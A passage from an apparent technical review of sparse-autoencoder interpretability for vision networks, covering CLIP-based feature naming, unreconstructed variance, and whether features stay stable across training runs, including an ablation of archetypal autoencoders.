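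CFM names features without using their activation regions. CLIP represents images and phrases in the same space, so Wittenmayer and colleagues can compare a feature's direction with the vectors for a large vocabulary of phrases and choose the closest phrase. Two features with identical regions can then get different names, which is impossible with Network Dissection. For detailed features, they first add the directions of the parent features, because the detail means little alone. For example, a feature for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron" until they added the direction for potatoes.

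This naming works less well for textures and geometric patterns, the properties that matter most here. Their features often have no matching phrase, and some receive the name of an object with a similar shape, such as "pigs knuckles". The method also requires a network trained with text, which rules out VGG-16 and InceptionV1. An alternative is to describe each feature from the images that activate it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds such a captioning step to the automatic evaluation of vision autoencoders and checks the descriptions against ones that people wrote. These descriptions can still fail to distinguish two features that are active on the same patches, unless some of the images separate them.

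### Information that the features leave out

The reconstruction is never perfect. CFM's main version recovers about 73% of the variance on images held out from its training collection, leaving about 27% that no feature captures. Cirillo and colleagues point out that the learned features are not guaranteed to include the concept an analyst is looking for. If the difference between two units that share a region is in the part that isn't reconstructed, the autoencoder will not show it. DUNE avoids this loss by splitting the units' weights exactly.

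What the features miss seems to matter little for some tasks. A classifier trained on CFM's features reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one trained directly on CLIP's output. On photographs of 365 kinds of place, CFM's features did slightly better (55.4% against 55.1%). But a classifier can succeed without every colour and texture, so its accuracy does not show that the features cover everything the units respond to.

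Adding features does not solve this cleanly, because a larger set may also split one feature into several narrower ones. CFM's nested training partly addresses this splitting because it keeps coarse features alongside the narrow ones, and the co-occurrence values show how they are related. When Wittenmayer and colleagues compared sets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features, larger sets improved classification but lowered a score for how consistently each feature picks out the same content.

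### Different features from a second run

An autoencoder trained twice on the same data can learn different features if its random starting values differ. To measure this, Fel and colleagues pair each direction from one run with its counterpart in another and average the cosine similarities. On DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.71 for one with the ordinary penalty. They interpret values around 0.5 as meaning that about half the concepts return. But the average alone does not show how many features return, because 0.54 would also result if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

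The archetypal autoencoder makes the learned directions more consistent between runs by requiring each one to be a weighted average of typical activation vectors, which a clustering method selects beforehand. A relaxed version that allows small deviations from these averages raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 and reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK (an R² of 89.3% against 89.5%).

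Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that this stability comes from the starting point. Every run's directions start out equal to the same typical vectors, found by clustering, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins. To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start. The table shows the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two runs on DINOv2.

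| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, same start as archetypal | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The shared start alone made the runs more similar than the archetypal constraint did. A second experiment, in a small language model, tracked runs that started from different random directions. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. The constraint might still help elsewhere, because the vision test used only photographs of rabbits and neither experiment tried other settings. But agreement between runs with the same start is weak evidence that the features are real.

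The criticism does not affect the archetypal autoencoder's other results, some of which concern convolutional networks. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single features could detect each object from averaged activations. On a ResNet, accuracy was 96.3% for the archetypal version and 81.5% for TopK. Each set had between 9 and 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, which makes TopK's result poor. But the objects in these collages lay side by side, so a collage of one shape in several colours and textures would be a closer test of whether an autoencoder can separate features that share a region.
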